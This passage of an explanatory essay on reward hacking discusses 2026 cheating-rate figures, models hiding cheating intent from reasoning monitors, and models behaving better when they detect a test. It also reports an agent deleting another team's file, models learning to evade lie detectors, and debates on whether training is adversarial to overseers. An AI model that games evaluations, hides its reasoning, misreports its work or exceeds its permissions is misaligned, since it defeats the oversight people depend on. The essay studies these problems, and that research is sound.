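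A penalty on a model's written reasoning can have a similar effect. Reasoning models reason in writing before they answer, and this text often reveals shortcuts that can't be seen in the answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent, which made its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

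### Do the newest models cheat less?

The latest independent figures are encouraging. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The table also includes four rates for other models from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

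| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Google's two newer models also cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though they may differ from it in size and purpose as well as age. The figures don't show what lowered the rates, so we can't tell from them which of the methods above works at this scale.

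An average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than exploiting an evaluator. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

The rates also depend on whether a model identifies its task as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests, which peralice calls very tentative, in an environment built to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same announcement hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. If Fable 5.2 can recognise a test without the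 announcement, its measured cheating rate on any benchmark may be too low. On peralice's own set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both.

Other tests from 2026, mostly of earlier models, found much more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July study by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 such tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the successful attempts. The models searched for published solutions or read the answers from the testing system. Instructions with explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5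 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions.

Cheating also spreads when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing another agent's attempt. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, since most agents copied it anyway. Catching an exploit is therefore not enough if other agents can still see it in a shared record of their work.

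After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and is fixing or removing training environments that reward misconduct. But it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

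## Is training an adversary of its overseers?

Attackers of computer systems study each new defence and look for a way round it. Researchers disagree about whether AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system. If developers do, a method that works today may stop working because they rely on it.

### Nobody is plotting

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that training is not an adversary of its overseers. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity and thinks that AI alignment calls for the mindset of computer security. A security filter that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn which ones get through. But in Pope's view, a method that gave an AI system good values 99 per cent of the time would be very close to a full solution, because gradient descent will not change its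 inductive biases (its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others) in response to the method's success.

Pope accepts that users who work hard to make a chatbot misbehave are adversaries, and that a badly misaligned AI would be one too once it existed. But an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the training that might prevent it. Pope also doesn't think good values have to withstand every possible input. Starvation or torture could make almost anyone act badly, but we still call people good if they try to stay out of such situations.

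In the discussion that followed, Pope said the real research question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and credited large pretrained models with much of the progress. A model pretrained on a lot of text is less likely to fit a few examples with a shortcut. One commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Before starting such a search, developers need to ask whether they would want the program that scores best.

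### An adversary can be simple

Adam Gleave and co-authors at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, came to a different conclusion in the same year. They considered AI systems that developers train with the help of other AI systems, such as reward models. They rated how able the main system is to exploit its helper, and how strong its incentive is to do so. These are some of their ratings, which they call subjective:

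| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that only inspect the trained model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning gets a high rating for incentive because training maximizes the reward model's score, and an output that fools the reward model scores higher. Imitation only has to match the demonstrations, which also limits it to about human performance. The adversary doesn't have to be clever, and Gleave and co-authors note that it may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent.

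They doubt that more capable helpers will be safe from exploitation. Their main evidence comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still have flaws that training can find. However, the opponent could earn its reward only by beating KataGo, whereas a policy that trains against a reward model can often earn its reward by doing the task well.

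### Agents that aim at their evaluations

Alex Turner drew a distinction in 2022 that helps separate these two views. Imagine a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, he would behave the same either way. But suppose she has a crush on his gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves the teacher. The boy who cares about her ratings starts spending time near the teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds larger errors in her judgement, while the boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for them.

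Turner calls the first arrangement grader-optimization and thinks it is hopeless with a very capable agent. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against such an agent, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. The argument is about what a trained agent is motivated to do. It does not cover giving rewards during training, because a reward changes the agent without necessarily becoming its goal. For example, OpenAI's boat could learn to circle the lagoon without any idea of a score.

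Turner also appeals to a design rule from *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch. They may still keep the AI off the internet as a fallback, just as a nuclear plant has a concrete shell although nobody plans for the core to melt.

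The rule exists because a search may cover strategies that its designers never imagined, so they can't be confident that it will find nothing. Arbital treats how to follow the rule as a major open problem. A general search for ways to fetch coffee covers ways to keep the AI from being switched off, since an AI that is off can't fetch coffee. If the designers rule out one of these, the search may return the next best one.

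Reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected exploits looks a lot like the toaster, because the evaluator rewards the exploit and the monitor then cancels that reward. Ward and colleagues' method of deleting the neurons that learned from flagged exploits comes closer to following the rule, because it doesn't change the reward.

### Patches against growing optimization

Beren Millidge, whose distinction between direct and amortized optimization made trained policies look like the safer kind, gave a bleaker account of reinforcement learning in August 2026. Millidge regards "reward hacking" as a misleading name for a misspecified reward. The policy has found behaviour that scores highly on the reward its developers gave it, but that they don't want. The behaviour they want is often only a local optimum, and the exploit scores higher. Developers therefore start training near the intended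 behaviour and patch the reward to discourage the policy from leaving it.

Millidge expects these barriers to fail eventually. Longer and more open-ended tasks offer many more ways around them, and the computing power behind the search grows every year while people still write the patches by hand. Developers could automate the defence by training the evaluator against the policy, which Millidge thinks will probably work in the short term and fail in the long term. The policy can collect as many scores as it has computing power for, but the evaluator's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of human labels.

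The long term could be far off, as Millidge also says. A program that learns to play Go could in theory win by hacking the computer it runs on, but training is unlikely to find a solution so far from ordinary play. The faults in July's break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, were basic. Some tasks were impossible, the verifier didn't detect this, and hardly anyone was monitoring the agents. Any sensible judge would have known that breaking into another company's systems was wrong, but the reward didn't reflect that.

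One of Millidge's remedies is a right of appeal. An agent that finds a required file missing could stop and report it, with evidence that another system can check. It would also state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and earn

$$-(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose that an appeal really has a 30 per cent chance. An agent that says 30 per cent loses 0.21 points on average, and one that says 90 per cent loses 0.57, so exaggeration doesn't pay. If appeals work, an agent with an impossible task no longer has cheating as its only way to a reward. Millidge adds random checks for appeals that the agent should have made but didn't, because otherwise training would discourage appeals.

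### Four things an attacker does

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "adversary". A human attacker typically favours inputs on which the defence makes mistakes, finds another way in after a repair, develops an understanding of how the defence works, and pursues the same goal wherever there is an opportunity. Reinforcement learning does only some of these things.

It does favour inputs on which the evaluator errs. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $\tilde r=r^*+e$. The policy gradient then splits into two parts:

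$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

Training reinforces an output that the evaluator overrates by half a point as strongly as one that is really half a point better, provided the error is systematic. The resulting pull toward exploits is still weaker than an attacker's. An attacker has no use for honest solutions, but the optimizer reinforces them as readily as exploits with the same score.

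Reinforcement learning also finds another flaw after a patch if training continues. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the most common exploit, another soon replaced it. The optimizer had no record of the patch and did not respond to it. The second exploit was already earning reward, and it spread once the first was blocked. The patch would have held if the policy had not been producing another exploit that earned more reward than its honest attempts.

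Something similar happens inside a network even when there is no evaluator to fool. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses a model that learns from examples of mathematics written in pirate slang. A developer who wants only the mathematics might remove from every update the directions that correspond to pirate speech. This fails because matching the examples still requires pirate speech, so every update still pushes the model towards it, and the model learns to express it in another way. A method can therefore fail without any change in the inductive biases of training, as long as the objective still favours the behaviour the method is meant to prevent.

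The optimizer does not form a representation of the evaluator, since it receives only scores. Some older algorithms train a second network to predict the score, which could be considered a crude representation, but they use its predictions only as a baseline. The model being trained is different from the optimizer. If it is a large language model, its training text included a lot about tests and graders, and it can reason about the one it faces.

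The optimizer also doesn't pursue anything outside training, because it is a procedure that ends when the developer stops the run. The boat's policy keeps circling afterwards, but it doesn't look for new lagoons. An agent that kept seeking high ratings after its release would be like the boy who cares about his mother's ratings. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question about trained models.

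Reinforcement learning is therefore an adversary of its evaluator in a limited sense, but not of the people who run it. Gleave and co-authors are right that an evaluator can come under sustained attack, even though, as Pope points out, nobody is plotting.

### When 99 per cent stays 99 per cent

Pope's claim about reliable methods holds most clearly when the method is not part of the score. Suppose a developer has a way of choosing training data that produces a well-behaved model in 99 runs out of 100. The next run carries nothing over from the earlier ones, so it is just as likely to succeed. That likelihood might change with a different kind of model or task, but the method's past success gives no reason to expect that.

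If the method is part of the score, its success rate can change with the policy, as the accuracy of the unit tests did in the list task. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of exploits. If it misses them at random, exploits earn almost no reward and rarely spread. But if it always misses one kind, that kind can spread until the unchanged detector catches almost no exploits.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, put a detector into the training signal in this way. Theirs reads a language model's internal activity and flags likely lies. They used it to label pairs of answers, counting a truthful answer as worth 1 point, an undetected lie as worth 2 and a detected lie as worth −1, and trained a reward model on the labels. If the detector catches a lie with probability $d$, the lie is worth on average

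$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d,$$

which is more than the truth only if $d$ is below one third. The detectors caught well over half of the lies in the original data, so lying at random would not have paid. With GRPO, models nevertheless learned to lie most of the time when the detector was one of the weaker ones. They must have found kinds of lie that the detector or the reward model systematically misjudged. In one extreme case, with almost no KL penalty, the answers all followed a single template that began with a remark about caution.

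GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught nearly all lies or when the KL penalty was strong. DPO, which doesn't sample new answers from the model during training, produced much less lying with the same weak detectors. This supports the idea that a detector is more vulnerable when the learner chooses the detector's inputs.

An oversight technique can also keep working when its output is part of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to correct its own false claims. They trained *probes*, small networks that read another model's internal activity, to judge whether a retraction or correction had dealt with a false claim, and used the probes' scores in the reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could change what it wrote but couldn't raise its score by changing its own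 internal activity.

The complete system was 58 per cent less likely to make false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Most of the rest came from detecting suspect claims as the model wrote and inserting corrections, with the probes choosing the best of 32 candidates. So the figure is weaker evidence of how the reward shaped the model than it first appears. But Goodfire, where the work was done, reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that a probe could still detect false claims from the trained model's own activity.

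The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Adding anything to the training objective creates pressure to break it, but training usually settles on whatever is easiest. A detector therefore has to be extremely robust if fooling it is the only way to score well, but if good behaviour also scores well, fooling the detector only has to be harder to learn than behaving well. A language model can probably correct a false claim, which may be partly why the probes survived.

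Developers can also retrain the detector whenever the model gets past it. The post's author expects this to make training more effective but worries that repeated retraining may leave a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, a developer can probably train a fresh one afterwards and read the model again. Several people in the discussion wanted to keep at least one detector out of training as an independent check.

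Even a check of this kind can lose some of its value if developers use it to decide whether to abandon a run or change its settings, because, as Gleave and co-authors point out, this selects to some extent for models that pass the check. Suppose that a final audit passes every good model and 1 per cent of bad ones. If 90 per cent of runs produce a good model, only about one in 900 of the models that pass is bad. If only 1 per cent of runs do, and the developer repeats the training until a model passes, the chance that the passing model is bad is about one half. Sampling until a verifier accepts has the same ceiling, but reaching it takes far longer when every sample is a complete training run.

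### Less reinforcement learning?

If the danger comes from letting the learner produce its own inputs, developers could try to do less of that. Leong (2024) raised this question on the forum LessWrong in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, and suggested imitation as one alternative. Leong also noted that this could backfire, because if someone reached a given level of ability without reinforcement learning, others could add it and build a more capable system.

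One reply objected that reinforcement learning is too varied for a single answer. A simulated walker could be rewarded at every step for matching recorded human movements, which would leave it little freedom. If it were instead rewarded only for reaching a distant place, it might exploit an error in the physics simulation to launch itself there. But a learner that starts from nothing almost never reaches a distant reward by chance, so in practice developers have to supply guidance, which narrows the possible solutions. This is less reassuring for language models, because pretraining already enables them to reach many distant rewards.

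Another reply argued that without reinforcement learning, developers might need a much smarter model to get the same usefulness. If the danger depends mainly on how smart the model is, giving up reinforcement learning would be a bad trade. The reply instead recommended cutting particular kinds of reinforcement learning, above all training on outcomes that a model can achieve by exploiting the reward process. It expressed less concern about having people read a complete attempt and rate it without regard to the outcome, though a model might still learn to flatter them.

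The second reply fits the evidence on evaluator flaws better than a simple limit on the amount of training. A policy has nothing to exploit in a flawless proof checker, however long it trains, but even a short run against a judge that accepts a lone bracket as an answer may be enough to ruin the policy.

### What to expect from larger runs

Pope and Millidge could both be right about how training works and still expect different results from more of it. Much depends on how many flaws an evaluator has that the policy reaches only rarely. Suppose that an exploit takes over once it has had time to earn 270 rewards at its initial rate, which is roughly what the timings in Lyu and colleagues' main experiments imply. Suppose also that the most exposed flaw initially earns eight rewards per step, the next four, the next two, and so on. Exploits of four flaws would then have time to take over in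 a run of 300 steps, and exploits of seven in a run of 3,000. The developer would have to make three more patches for ten times as much training, and each patch would last longer than the one before.

But rare flaws may be more numerous than common ones. If the number of flaws doubles each time the exposure halves, the shorter run is long enough to find 15 flaws and the longer one 127. A developer who writes patches by hand would soon fall behind. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns, too few to show which case is more realistic.

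On Pope's view, methods that stay outside the score should work about as often on larger models as on smaller ones, and better pretraining should make models less inclined to game their instructions. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit this, though their cause is unknown. Gleave and co-authors would expect learned evaluators to become more accurate on average but remain exploitable, most seriously where they supply the reward. If Millidge is right, the time between one patch and the next exploit should shrink as training grows, and the exploits should become more general, as when models learn that breaking out of a test environment is often rewarded. On Turner's argument, things will get worse with capability if trained agents come to care about their evaluations, but the argument implies no forecast for training as such.

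Developers could test part of this directly by patching each exploit as it appears, continuing the same run, and recording how long the next exploit takes to appear. They would identify exploits with an audit that never affects the reward. If the delays get longer with each patch, the supply of reachable flaws is running out. Delays that stay short, or that get shorter when the same experiment uses more computing power, would support Millidge's view.
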